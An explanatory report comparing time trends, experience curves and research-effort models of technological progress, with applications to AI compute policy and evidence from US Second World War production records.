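# Is AI Progress Driven by Elapsed Time or by Cumulative Deployment and Investment?

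## What would it mean for time, or for effort, to drive progress?

Most manufactured goods become cheaper, or better for the same money, over time. Economists and engineers explain this in two broad ways. One is that improvement depends on elapsed time, with a roughly constant percentage gain each year. The other is that it depends on activity, meaning how many units people have made, how much they have invested, or how much research they have done. Activity normally grows over time, so both explanations usually fit the data. If activity fell, improvement would continue at about the same rate under the first explanation but slow under the second.

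Some people want to limit how widely developers deploy artificial intelligence (AI) systems, others want to limit the money or chips used to build them, and others would pause development outright. They all expect that reducing these activities would delay dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks. Such measures would cause little delay if AI improves with time regardless of what anyone restricts. If it improves with activity, the delay depends on which activity matters and how strongly. Three simple models that predate today's AI systems make these possibilities precise enough to test.

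### Progress by the calendar

The best-known time trend comes from computer chips. Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, asked in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) how many components a chip should have to make each component as cheap as possible. Adding components spreads the cost of silicon and packaging over more of them, but it also makes a larger share of the chips faulty. Moore put the cheapest number at about 50 and wrote that it had been roughly doubling every year. At that rate, it would reach 65,000 by 1975. The trend line was based on only five data points, for 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's page on the forecast, *1965*.

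The generalised form of Moore's law applies the same pattern to the cost of any technology:

cost = c0·exp(−m·t)

Here t is the time in years, c0 is the cost at the start, and m is the rate of improvement. The function exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets, so the cost falls by the same percentage every year. Moore also expected the cost of a component to fall to a tenth within five years, which corresponds to an m of about 0.46, or a drop of 37 per cent a year. The pace varies widely between technologies. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) gives annual performance gains ranging from 3 to 65 per cent.

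The formula has no term for production, spending or research. Taken literally, it makes progress "inexorable", as Nagy, Farmer and colleagues put it in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). But time does not itself make a technology cheaper. It stands in for causes that the formula leaves out, and *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) lists scientific advances, spillovers from other technologies and larger-scale production among them. Moore's own forecast assumed that makers could produce the bigger circuits in moderate quantities, and Moore thought that raising the share of working chips would take engineering effort. The defensible version of the time trend is therefore a claim about exogenous progress, meaning improvement that would have happened regardless of how much anyone produced of the technology or spent on it.

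### Progress by making more

The experience curve is older. In 1936 T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the American aircraft firm Curtiss-Wright, published a study of what aeroplanes cost to build. Wright looked at the average labour cost over all the aeroplanes built so far, and proposed that this average falls by a constant step each time the number built doubles, as *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses* describes it. Material costs fell too, but Wright found them much less responsive to experience, according to *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019). In its general form, also known as Wright's law, the model reads:

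cost = c0·x^(−w)

Here x is cumulative production, the number of units ever made. The symbol c0 is now the cost of the first unit, and w measures how strongly cost responds to experience. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so the cost falls by the fraction 1 − 2^(−w), which is called the learning rate. If w is 0.32, the learning rate is 20 per cent, so a product whose first unit costs $100 will cost $80 at the second unit, $64 at the fourth and $51 at the eighth. Each further 20 per cent cut requires making as many new units as have been made so far. A factory that has made 1,000 units and makes 100 a year will take ten years to achieve the next cut and twenty years to achieve the one after that.

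Basnet and Magee point out that Wright studied a fixed aeroplane design. Workers got used to the job, used material better and acquired better tools. Moore, by contrast, compared a succession of new designs. The Boston Consulting Group brought the two ideas closer in 1966 when it applied Wright's to overall cost. It called the result the "experience curve" to distinguish it from the older "learning curve" for labour hours, as Henderson recounts in *The Experience Curve*. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of rocket launch costs, defines the broader concept to include new processes, changes in market structure and whole new generations of a product, so "experience" no longer means just practice on a factory floor. Nagy and colleagues describe cumulative production as a proxy for the effort people have invested, with knowledge accumulating and never being lost.

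### Progress by research

In the 1950s, economists' models of long-run growth treated technology as something that simply improved with time. Kenneth Arrow objected in 1962 that "trend projections are basically a confession of ignorance" and that they offer governments nothing to act on (quoted in *Arrow’s ‘Learning by Doing’ and Complexity Economics*). He instead attributed improvement to experience, which he measured by cumulative investment in new equipment.

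Later economists modelled research directly. Many of their early models implied that an economy with more researchers would grow permanently faster. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised countries contradicted this, and proposed a modified model. In the notation that AI forecasters now use, it says:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ

A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is the speed at which it is rising at a given moment. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". E is the current research input, for instance the number of researchers at work. The two Greek letters carry most of the argument, and Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, explains both. Lambda (λ) allows for duplication. If it equals 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast; if it equals 0.5, they get in each other's way enough that doubling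 their number adds only about 41 per cent. Beta (β) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the technology advances. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the left-hand side into a percentage growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A ∝ E^λ / A^β

If β is zero, a research team of constant size delivers the same percentage gain every year, and the result looks like a time trend. If β is above zero, the same team's percentage gains shrink, and only a growing research effort can hold them steady. If the research input grows at a constant rate, the growth rate of technology eventually settles at λ/β times that rate. With λ at 1 and β at 2, for example, research that expands by 10 per cent a year sustains technological growth of 5 per cent a year. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* makes the returns to AI software research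 depend on the same two effects, how fast the easy improvements run out and how much parallel researchers reduce one another's productivity.

The experience curve is a special case of this model. Let A be the quantity of a product that one dollar buys, so that A rises as the cost falls. The formula c0·x^(−w) follows from the research-effort equation if λ is 1, β is 1/w, and annual production takes the place of research. A learning rate of 20 per cent corresponds to a β of about 3. The two models can therefore describe the same relationship between effort and progress, but the experience curve measures effort by production and the research-effort model measures it by research.

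### Predicting progress and causing it

A variable can predict progress very well without driving it. Suppose two analysts forecast the cost of a product that sells for $100 today. One uses a time trend in which cost falls 20 per cent a year. The other uses an experience curve in which cost falls 20 per cent with each doubling of cumulative production, which happens to double every year. Both expect a cost of $51 after three years, so a correct forecast would not show whether time or production drove the decline. The two models also fit real data about equally well.

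Now suppose the factory closes for the next three years. Under the time trend, the cost at which it could reopen keeps falling, to $26. Under the experience curve, it stays at $51 because nobody has made anything. Under the research-effort model, technology advances during the closure only if the researchers keep working.

| Model | Production stops, research goes on | Research stops, production goes on | Both stop |
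|---|---|---|---|
| Time trend | Progress continues | Progress continues | Progress continues |
| Experience curve | Progress stops | Progress continues | Progress stops |
| Research-effort model | Progress continues | Progress stops | Progress stops |

These are the pure cases, but a technology may well depend on both its own production and exogenous progress. Shutting down production would then slow improvement without ending it.

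A partial cut in research has a different effect from a complete halt. Suppose research input normally doubles every two years, and a government halves it once and then lets it grow at the old rate from the lower level. In the research-effort model, the growth rate of technology dips and then recovers, and technology ends up about two years behind where it would have been. To keep widening the gap, the government would also have to slow the growth of research input.

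All of this assumes that the variable in the formula is the cause. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, explain why a well-fitting experience curve does not establish that. Causation may also run from low costs to high output, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Factors outside the industry, such as knowledge from other industries or better economic institutions, may lower costs too, in which case the curve would overstate the effect of production. Even when the cause lies inside the industry, cumulative production may be only a proxy for it. If a firm always spends a tenth of its sales on research, its cumulative output and cumulative research will rise together, and its costs will follow an experience curve even if every saving came from research. In that case, limiting sales without cutting the research budget would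 not slow the fall in costs.

The time trend can lead to the opposite mistake, because a steady yearly gain may depend on a steady yearly rise in effort and would change if that rise did. Governments that subsidise a young industry to make its products cheaper, or restrict an industry to hold it back, are betting that activity causes progress.

### What counts as experience in AI

Wright could measure production by counting aeroplanes, but AI has no equally obvious unit, because a developer trains a model once, at great expense, and then runs copies of it for millions of people. Comparing the possible units requires a few basic terms.

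Engineers measure computation in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation. Training compute is the computation used to train a particular AI model. Experiment compute is the computation developers use for research trials, rather than to train the models they release. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same performance with less training compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also includes better training data, which has much the same effect, so "algorithmic" is a slight misnomer. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from algorithmic progress. If methods become three times as efficient while training compute doubles, effective compute rises sixfold.

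Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, put these quantities into the research-effort model. Their A is the efficiency of AI methods and their E is experiment compute. Training compute, C, enters separately, and an AI system's ability depends on the product A·C. They measure ability by the system's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the system completes at a stated success rate. Computing power therefore improves ability directly through training and indirectly through the experiments that improve the methods.

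Leaving human researchers out of E is a strong assumption. Whitfill and colleagues call it plausible and choose it partly because it keeps the mathematics simple. In an appendix, they replace E with E^(1−α)·L^α, where L is research labour and α, between 0 and 1, sets its weight. In that version, a freeze on experiment compute slows algorithmic progress but does not stop it, as long as developers keep hiring.

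Other forecasters have based their projections on calendar time. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, made a simple projection in which time horizons grow exponentially with the date. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) starts from that trend but adjusts it, on the grounds that compute, labour and data will not keep growing at the same rates for ever.

To draw an experience curve for AI, an analyst must choose a measure of experience for the x-axis, and at least three are reasonable. Cumulative research spending is the closest to Arrow's investment, and it covers salaries and data as well as chips. Cumulative compute is easier to define physically, though the analyst still has to decide whether to include experiments or the computation that serves customers. Cumulative use by customers is arguably the closest to "doing" in Wright's sense, provided that the developer gets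 back something it can learn from. Analysts in other fields make similar choices. *From Sputnik to Starship*, for example, measures experience by the payload capacity launched rather than the number of rockets.

The choice matters because policies affect some of these more than others. A ban on public release cuts customer use at once but leaves the laboratory running. It may even free chips for experiments, although the lost revenue could shrink research budgets later. A compute cap, a legal or agreed limit on the computation used to train AI models, holds down C, but A can keep rising, and effective compute with it, unless the cap also covers experiments. Limits on investment restrict new spending on both chips and salaries but leave existing chips and knowledge in place. An analyst who equates experience with customer use would expect a release ban to halt progress, while one who equates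 it with research spending would expect almost no immediate effect, even though both views might have fitted past progress well.

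## Why do both models fit past data almost equally well?

Decades of cost records rarely show whether time trends or experience curves are the right explanation for falling costs. Time trends use elapsed time and experience curves use cumulative production, but in most industries cumulative production has grown by a fairly steady percentage each year, so the two variables have risen almost together.

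### Sahal's identity

Suppose that cumulative production grows at a constant rate g, so that x = x0·exp(g·t), where x0 is the number of units already made at the start. Putting this into the experience curve, cost = c0·x^(−w), gives:

cost = c0·x0^(−w)·exp(−w·g·t)

The terms before "exp" are constant over time, so the result is a time trend with m = w·g. Sahal pointed this out in 1979, and the relationship is now called Sahal's identity.

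If a product has a learning rate of 20 per cent, w is about 0.32. If its cumulative production doubles every two years, g is about 0.35 and m is about 0.11. The cost then falls by 10.6 per cent a year, and both models describe the fall equally well. If sales later weaken and cumulative production takes four years to double, the cost falls by only 5.4 per cent a year under the experience curve, but still by 10.6 per cent under the time trend. A product that cost $100 when growth slowed would cost $57 ten years later under the experience curve and $33 under the time trend.

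The Boston Consulting Group (BCG) has long told managers that when cumulative output grows at a steady percentage rate, cost changes by a constant percentage each year.

The identity also works in reverse. If cost falls at a steady rate m for reasons unrelated to production, and cumulative production happens to grow at a steady rate g, an analyst will still find an experience curve, with w = m/g. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, report that the costs of beer and of isopropyl alcohol, a common solvent, each fell by a little under 4 per cent a year. But cumulative production grew by about 16 per cent a year for beer and about 2 per cent for the alcohol, so the fitted learning rates are 15 per cent and 69 per cent. The alcohol makers may really have learned far more from each doubling, or both industries might have improved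 by nearly 4 per cent a year anyway, with the learning rates differing only because cumulative production of beer grew faster.

Cumulative production grows steadily even when yearly production does not, because a running total smooths out good and bad years. If a factory has made 1,000 units and normally makes 100 a year, halving its output for a year lowers the growth of the total only from 10 per cent to 5. In the 39 years of data on primary aluminium that Lafond and colleagues used, the yearly growth of production typically differed from its average by about 26 percentage points, compared with only about 4 for cumulative production.

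### Forecasting costs that are already known

A formula can fit past data closely and still forecast badly. Nagy and colleagues therefore tested six formulas by hindcasting. For every possible starting year, they fitted each formula only to data from before that year, then compared its forecasts with the costs recorded in later years. The 62 technologies they studied came from chemicals, computer hardware, energy and a mixed group that included beer, and each had between 10 and 39 years of unbroken data on cost and production.

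| Formula | Cost depends on | Forecasting record |
|---|---|---|
| Time trend | Time | Slightly worse than the experience curve at long range |
| Experience curve | Cumulative production | Best overall |
| Lagged experience curve | Cumulative production up to the previous year | About as good as the experience curve |
| Goddard | Production in the current year | Worse at short range |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Current production and earlier cumulative production | Worse at long range |
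| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | Fitted past data well but forecast erratically, so Nagy and colleagues dropped it |

The five remaining formulas produced 37,745 forecast errors. Nagy and colleagues measured each error as the gap between the logarithms of the actual and predicted costs. They found that the square root of this gap grew by about 0.025 for each additional year ahead. A typical cost forecast was off by roughly 10 per cent after one year, 50 per cent after ten years and a factor of nearly three after twenty. Forecast accuracy varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

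The experience curve's lead over the time trend only just approached statistical significance. The test also favored the experience curve, which forecasts cost from cumulative production, by supplying production figures that a real forecaster would have to predict. The lead was narrow because of Sahal's identity. When Nagy and colleagues measured w directly for each technology, it nearly matched m/g.

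Errors of this size would hide the difference between the models for some time even if production departed from its past trend. In the earlier example, where the growth of cumulative production halves, the two forecasts differ by 6 per cent after one year and 12 per cent after two, and neither gap is larger than a typical forecast error. An analyst following one technology would need several years of unusual production to tell clearly from its costs which model fits better.

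Lafond and colleagues ran a similar contest on 51 technologies, using a method that Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, had developed for time trends. They modelled yearly changes in cost instead of its level, which lets random shocks accumulate. A bad year then raises the starting point for all later years. Under the time trend, the expected squared error of a forecast is:

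s²·(h + h²/n)

Here s² is the variance of the yearly shocks, h is the number of years ahead, and n is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The h inside the brackets comes from unpredictable future shocks. The term h²/n comes from misjudging the trend, and it is the larger of the two when h exceeds n. For a forecast ten years ahead from five yearly changes, it accounts for two-thirds of the total.

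For the experience curve, the formula is the same except that it multiplies h²/n by

(future growth)² / [(average past growth)² + variance of past growth]

where "growth" means the yearly growth of cumulative production. If that growth has been constant and stays so, the fraction equals 1 and the experience curve has no advantage. If past growth varied a lot, the fraction is smaller, because the analyst has seen how cost responds to both fast and slow growth. Smooth cumulative production therefore makes the models hard to tell apart and also deprives the experience curve of the variation it would need to forecast better.

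The results matched this theory. When one model forecast too high, the other usually did too, and by a similar amount. The experience curve did slightly better overall, but it again had the advantage of using actual future production figures. Its lead was clearest for the longest forecasts, but there were few of those.

Some studies have favored one model more clearly. Lafond and colleagues note that Alberth (2008) found the experience curve vastly superior in a test that measured forecast horizons in doublings of production instead of years. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* cites evidence for the time-based model from Magee and colleagues (2016), who studied technologies in which the number of patents did not grow exponentially. Performance still improved exponentially, which suggested that the trend does not depend on effort. But patents are an imperfect measure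 of research and do not measure production at all, so this result is stronger evidence against a simple link between patenting and progress than against the experience curve.

The choice of data limits all these comparisons. Lafond and colleagues took most of their cases from published experience curves, which probably over-represent products whose costs fell as output rose. They also left out the electric range, a kitchen appliance, because its production had not grown and their method of estimating earlier output requires growth. But products with flat sales are where the two models' predictions should differ. Nagy and colleagues acknowledge that their database has too few cases of non-exponential production to tell the models apart.

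### When lower costs cause higher production

An experience curve can appear even where experience has no effect on costs. *How useful are learning curves, really?*, from the newsletter What's New Under the Sun, illustrates this with an imaginary solar industry. Costs fall by 20 per cent every two years for reasons unrelated to production, and each 20 per cent price cut doubles demand. By 1976 the industry has made 0.4 megawatts of panels. It sells another 0.4 over the next two years and 0.8 over the two years after that, so the total doubles to 0.8 and then to 1.6. Costs fall by 20 per cent with each doubling, just as they would with a learning rate of 20 per cent. Yet a subsidy that doubled production would not make the panels cheaper to produce.

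The economist William Nordhaus built a model in which both kinds of progress can occur. Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, was warning against the use of learning curves in climate policy models, where they had become a common way to represent technological change. In this report's notation, the model is:

cost = c0·x^(−w)·exp(−a·t)

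demand = D0·cost^(−ε)·exp(d·t)

The variable w is the true effect of experience, and a is the rate of exogenous progress. Epsilon (ε) measures how sensitive demand is to price. If ε is 2, a 1 per cent price cut raises demand by about 2 per cent. Demand also grows at a rate d for other reasons, such as rising incomes, and D0 is its starting level. The model assumes that price equals cost and that firms produce whatever customers demand.

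When everything grows steadily, cost falls at the rate m = a + w·g, and production grows at the rate g = d + ε·m. An analyst who fits an ordinary experience curve measures m/g. Solving the two equations gives:

measured w = (a + w·d) / (d + ε·a)

If there is no exogenous progress (a = 0), the measured value equals the true one, so in this simple model price-sensitive demand alone does not bias the estimate. If a is above zero, the analyst overestimates the effect of experience whenever the model can grow steadily, which requires w·ε to be below 1. Suppose the true learning rate is 10 per cent, exogenous progress is 4 per cent a year, demand grows by 8 per cent a year for reasons other than price, and ε is 1. The measured learning rate is then 26 per cent.

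The imaginary solar industry is an extreme case, with both w and d equal to zero. The measured value is then 1/ε, so the apparent learning rate depends entirely on how customers respond to prices. At the opposite extreme, customers ignore prices, so ε is zero and lower prices cannot increase production. The measured value is still too high, at w + a/d, because fitting an experience curve counts the exogenous progress as learning.

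Nordhaus's model has no random shocks. The economist Peter Thompson simulated an industry that did have them, as Lafond and colleagues recount in their study of wartime production. Cost in the simulation depended only on time and on shocks that persisted from one year to the next, while demand responded to price. Experience curves fitted to the simulated data still showed an effect of experience. If raw materials are cheap for several years, for example, costs stay below their trend, sales rise, and cumulative production climbs above its own trend. Low costs then coincide with high experience even though no one has learned anything.

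Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, accepts that the link between cost and cumulative output is one of the best-documented regularities in economics, but objects to calling it organisational learning without direct evidence. Wright offered three explanations for the falling cost of aeroplanes, and Thompson finds that only one clearly involves learning by the organisation. The other two could equally describe economies of scale, the savings that come from producing more at a time.

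A simple experience curve leaves out several causes of falling costs, including scale and research. *Experience, Learning, and Returns to Scale* (2014) argues that the usual estimates mix the effect of scale with that of experience. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen studied a chemical producer and found that cost followed experience most closely for the products on which the firm had run specific research projects. They argued that a firm expecting to make a lot of a product has more to gain from research into making it cheaply. If so, production matters through the research it encourages, and a temporary halt in production that left the firm's expectations intact might do little harm to progress.

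### Why a regression with both variables struggles

Time and cumulative production move so closely together that the data cannot separate their effects on cost. This problem, called collinearity, remains even in a regression that includes both variables to estimate how much of the change in cost goes with each.

In this section's first example, cost fell at a rate of about 0.112 while cumulative production grew at about 0.347. Since m = a + w·g, pure learning (a = 0, w = 0.32), pure exogenous progress (a = 0.112, w = 0) and an even split (a = 0.056, w = 0.16) all fit these figures. If growth were perfectly steady, no amount of data would favour any of these over the others.

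Real industries do not grow perfectly steadily, so a regression will produce separate estimates for the effects of time and experience. But those estimates depend on small fluctuations and can change sharply when the analyst adds a variable or uses a different sample. Reviewing earlier research, Lafond and colleagues report that when Papineau (2006) added a time trend to estimates for renewable energy technologies, the apparent effect of experience shrank greatly. Söderholm and Sundqvist (2007) had the same problem in some versions of their model. When they also included research spending, however, the time trend mostly absorbed the effect of research and left the effect of experience fairly stable.

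Analysts can also overrate time. Bahk and Gort (1993) studied individual factories and controlled for how modern their equipment was. The effect of calendar time then vanished or reversed, which suggests that what looked like automatic progress came from buying newer machines. In that case, progress that seems exogenous would also slow if investment stopped.

### The case for learning by doing

The critics showed that the usual curve would look much the same whether or not experience has an effect, so their argument does not rule one out. Defenders of learning by doing have responded by looking for evidence that does not depend on the curve.

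Some of the best evidence comes from a car factory. *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2012) found that each tenfold increase in cumulative production halved the average rate of defects, equivalent to a drop of about 19 per cent per doubling. *What's New Under the Sun* describes how some of the improvement came about. Two neighbouring parts sometimes fitted badly because the shape of a moulded component varied too much. Staff traced the fault and fixed it with a small change to the plastic. Workers sometimes left another part loosely bolted, so the plant changed their procedure and had others check the bolt.

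The plant did not change its production technology much during the year, so new machinery cannot explain the gains. A second shift that started midway through the year matched the first shift's defect rate on its first full day, after a week of training, so the knowledge did not reside only in experienced workers. Daily records also eased the collinearity problem. Regressions on weekly data gave time and experience effects of opposite sign, but regressions on daily data did not. These results are strong evidence that practice improves a fixed process, but they do not show how much practice contributes when an industry replaces its designs and factories over several decades.

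Auerswald, Kauffman, Lobo and Shell (2000) built a theoretical model of a firm whose production process has 100 steps. The firm makes the same amount in every period, so lower costs cannot raise its output. As it produces, it tries random changes and keeps those that help. Improvements are easy to find at first, when many steps are poor, and become rarer later. If changing one step also alters four others, productivity follows something close to an experience curve for much of the technology's life. Because the model assumes that experiments accompany production, it explains how learning by doing could create the curve but doesn't establish that it usually does.

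Defenders of the experience curve can also point out that young technologies tend to improve faster than mature ones. The curve accounts for this because early doublings of cumulative production take little time. But people forget the young technologies that never became cheaper, which makes the pattern look stronger than it is. Some mature technologies also keep improving. Corn yields, for example, still rise decade after decade, though farmers have grown corn for centuries.

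Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* supports the importance of production but rejects the standard formula. It found that a commercial aircraft maker's costs did not simply decline as its cumulative output grew. A model in which experience wears off over time fitted much better, and only part of the experience with one generation of aircraft carried over to the next. If this holds elsewhere, a long shutdown would stop progress and also make costs higher when production resumed.

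### What would settle the matter

More data of the usual kind would not help much. Researchers need cases where production rises and falls independently of time, for reasons other than the technology's cost. *What's New Under the Sun* describes an ideal experiment in which researchers would choose technologies at random, raise their production at different rates, later cut some of them to very low levels, and compare their costs with those of similar technologies left alone.

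Without an experiment, researchers can use instrumental variables, which means finding an outside influence that changes how much an industry produces but has no direct effect on its costs. Söderholm and Sundqvist did this for energy technologies. Researchers could use an experiment or instrumental variables to establish that more production lowers costs, but they wouldn't necessarily learn how much of the effect came through research.

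Nobody has run the ideal experiment, but the Second World War came close because military needs drove the output of ships, aircraft and vehicles up and then sharply down.

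## What happened when war, not price, set production?

The United States Army had 189,839 men when war broke out in Europe in September 1939, and more than 1.4 million when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942. American factories had to equip these forces and help supply Britain and the Soviet Union.

In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond and colleagues treat the war years as a natural experiment, an event that can partly substitute for a designed one. In peacetime, falling costs can raise output, but during the war the government bought what it needed to fight. Price was one of its criteria for placing contracts in 1940, but the War Production Board's March 1942 list left price out and put speed of delivery first.

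Wartime output climbed steeply, levelled off in 1943 and 1944, and fell in 1945, so cumulative production did not rise steadily over time. The correlation between cumulative production and time still ranged from 0.59 to 0.86, depending on the data. But an earlier study of the chemical industry had reported correlations above 0.9, and the wartime correlations were low enough to give some meaning to separate estimates of the effects of time and cumulative production.

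### An armoured car after its peak

Ford began making the M-20 armoured car in May 1943, and output peaked at about 400 a month that September. Output had dropped sharply by the following spring, but Ford kept building the car until June 1945 and made 3,773 in all. The labour needed for each car kept falling for almost the whole production run.

Hours per car kept falling when output dropped. This counts against economies of scale, because hours should have risen if the savings had come from making many cars at once. It fits both the time trend and the experience curve, since months went by and the total number of cars kept growing. The pace of the fall helps distinguish between these two. Cumulative production multiplied within the first few months and grew slowly afterwards. The monthly savings shrank as that growth slowed, whereas a time trend predicts the same percentage fall every month.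 Plotted against cumulative production on logarithmic scales, hours follow a nearly straight line, as the experience curve predicts.

### Three sets of wartime records

A single armoured car is weak evidence, so Lafond and colleagues assembled three datasets. The most detailed contains 152 monthly series of labour hours per unit. Of these, 124 cover aircraft, mostly at particular plants, 23 cover Ford products such as jeeps and tank engines, and five cover ships. The broadest has an early and a late unit cost for each of 523 products, from bombers to clothing. Greenwald found these costs in a formerly classified handbook in the National Archives. The third contains monthly indices of contract prices for the War Department and its branches, from January 1942 to August 1945.

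For the unit costs and contract prices, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer also had to estimate how much experience each industry had before the war, as they describe in *Online Appendix for “Can stimulating demand drive costs down?”* (2021). Americans had registered 4.89 million trucks before 1940, and factories made another 2.45 million during the war, so experience with trucks grew by only half. The country made 799 tanks in the First World War and 86,333 in the Second, so experience with tanks grew more than a hundredfold.

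The regressions use the cost formula from Nordhaus's model, written in monthly changes:

change in log cost = −a − w·(change in log x)

Here a is the monthly fall in cost when cumulative production, x, does not grow, and w measures the extra fall when it does. Lafond and colleagues estimated one value of a and one of w for each dataset. The 523 products have only two cost figures each, so for these they compared the whole change between the two dates.

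| Measure of cost | Average fall per month | Learning rate | Time trend per month | Time trend's share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit | 6.6% | 14% | 2.2% | 33% |
| Unit cost | 0.8% | 4% | 0.4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 0.8% | 7% | 0.4% | 54% |

Experience accounts for the rest of the fall in each case. Lafond and colleagues found that adding the current month's output to the regressions made almost no difference, which agrees with the M-20's record. In the version published in 2022, they conclude that experience and exogenous progress both mattered, "in roughly similar proportions".

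Those proportions are specific to the war, however, because they depend on how fast production was growing. In the contract data, experience grew by about 3.5 per cent a month. Had it grown by only 1 per cent a month, with the same a and w, prices would have fallen less, and the time trend would have accounted for about four-fifths of the fall. If anything carries over to another industry, it is the values of a and w rather than the even split.

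The rates are uncertain. Time and experience together explain only 13 per cent of the monthly variation in labour hours. When Lafond and colleagues modelled the level of hours instead of monthly changes, the time trend dropped to 0.4 per cent a month and they could not distinguish it from zero. When they used the previous month's experience instead of the current month's, the effect of experience halved and the time trend rose to 3.6 per cent. The time trend's share of the fall in hours could therefore be from under a tenth to more than half.

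The contract data are weaker still. The effect of experience vanished when each branch of the War Department was allowed its own time trend, though there were too few series to rule out the original estimate. According to Lafond and colleagues, doubling or halving all the estimates of pre-war experience would not change the main conclusion, although the effect of experience on contract prices would disappear if those estimates were 20 times too high.

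Results also varied widely by product. The Quartermaster branch paid rising prices for clothing and other common goods during the war, and Lafond and colleagues left that branch out of the pooled estimate. Adding a time trend reversed the sign of the estimated experience effect for medical and chemical supplies, but changed the estimate only slightly for ordnance, signals, transport and engineering equipment. Some of this variation is noise from short records, but Lafond and colleagues think enough of it is real that they advise governments to check a product's own history before subsidising it. An average learning rate is therefore a poor guide to how extra production would affect any one technology.

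### What changed inside the factories

Closer studies of aircraft plants and shipyards give a better idea of what "experience" stood for in these regressions.

*Learning by New Experiences* (Mishina, 1999) examines the Seattle plant where Boeing built the B-17 bomber. The five planes delivered in September 1941 took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labour each. Output peaked at 362 planes in March 1944, after which Boeing began converting the plant to the larger B-29. Average labour per plane had fallen to 15,316 hours by August, but the 100 B-17s delivered in December took 21,357 hours each. Unlike the M-20, the B-17 took more labour to build as production wound down.

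Mishina compared elapsed time, cumulative output, and the plant's highest monthly output to date as measures of experience. Each fitted the data closely overall, but time and cumulative output kept growing during the cutback and so predicted too few hours. Peak output predicted hours better, and once it was in the regression, cumulative output added almost no explanatory power. On this account, a plant improves only when it has to produce faster than ever before.

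The plant's history makes this plausible. Boeing had equipped it to build 75 planes a month and had nearly all the buildings and machinery in place by the end of 1942, so new equipment cannot explain most of the later improvement. The skill of individual workers cannot explain it either, because many of the experienced men enlisted or became supervisors, while the number of women, most of them new to factory work, rose from under 1,000 in 1941 to 16,000 by early 1944.

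The organisation of the work improved. Managers divided assembly into more and smaller sections, so more people could work on a plane without getting in one another's way. Better tools and clearer procedures produced parts that fitted the first time. The average time work spent in the building fell from 1.48 months in late 1942 to 0.48 months in 1944.

If Mishina is right, holding production steady would stop this kind of progress, rather than only slow it as the experience curve implies. But the evidence comes from one plant and one cutback. Mishina concedes that confusion over the switch to the B-29 might have hidden some continued learning, and Lafond and colleagues report that the case against cumulative production does not hold in their larger dataset.

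New machinery mattered more in the shipyards that built Liberty ships, the standard American cargo vessels of the war. Economists had long cited these yards as a classic case of learning by doing. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, added National Archives records of the yards' investment to the calculation and found that the estimated rate of learning changed. Lafond and colleagues summarise the result more strongly, saying that earlier studies had greatly overestimated learning and that labour productivity rose mostly because the yards had more capital. Thompson also found that part of the gain came at the expense of quality.

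One reason to put less weight on the labour-hours dataset is that hours can fall without costs falling much. A yard that buys a crane, for example, may need fewer workers per ship without making the ship much cheaper. Hours per unit fell more than seven times as fast as unit costs or contract prices, partly because the hours data come mainly from the fast-improving aircraft industry, but perhaps also because firms were replacing labour with machinery. Where firms did so, part of the apparent gain from experience came from investment.

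Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, questions whether wartime orders were really independent of price and productivity. Military need may have determined how many bombers the country ordered, but officials chose which plants would build them and favoured those they expected to deliver quickly. A plant could therefore receive more orders because it was about to improve. Ilzetzki found clear signs of this reverse causation in the usual learning regressions. Most of the series in the labour-hours dataset follow aircraft at individual plants, so the learning rate estimated from it may be too high for the same reason.

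To get around the problem, Ilzetzki measured demand for each production line by how many aircraft of the same broad type, such as fighters or bombers, all the other plants in the country were making. Military strategy drove shifts between these types, and any single plant's efficiency had little effect on them. At the average plant, a 1 per cent increase in demand raised productivity by about a third of 1 per cent, after allowing for longer use of the machinery. Over the following year, the gain was 60 to 100 per cent larger in plants already working close to capacity when the war began.

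Hard-pressed plants were more likely to replace near-handmade production with production lines. They also moved about 10 per cent of their production hours to outside plants within six months of a rise in demand, and they limited the growth in absenteeism more than other plants did. This is the strongest evidence from the war that demand raised productivity. It also suggests, as Mishina's study does, that much of the improvement came from managers solving urgent problems and not from repetition alone. Extra orders would have raised productivity less at a plant with spare capacity.

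### How far the result carries

The wartime records cover at most about five years and mainly concern the cost of making a fixed design. Boeing settled the basic design of the B-17 after building 134 of the eventual 6,981. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how far their findings apply to today's technologies, many of which improve through a succession of designs. Lower cost also doesn't imply better performance, since a factory can learn to make the same bomber with a tenth of the labour without making it any faster.

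Wartime firms also had limited reason to cut costs, because the government often renegotiated contracts to cover a firm's proven costs plus a "fair profit", typically between 5 and 13 per cent. Efficient suppliers could still hope for more orders, but firms facing ordinary competition might have learned faster.

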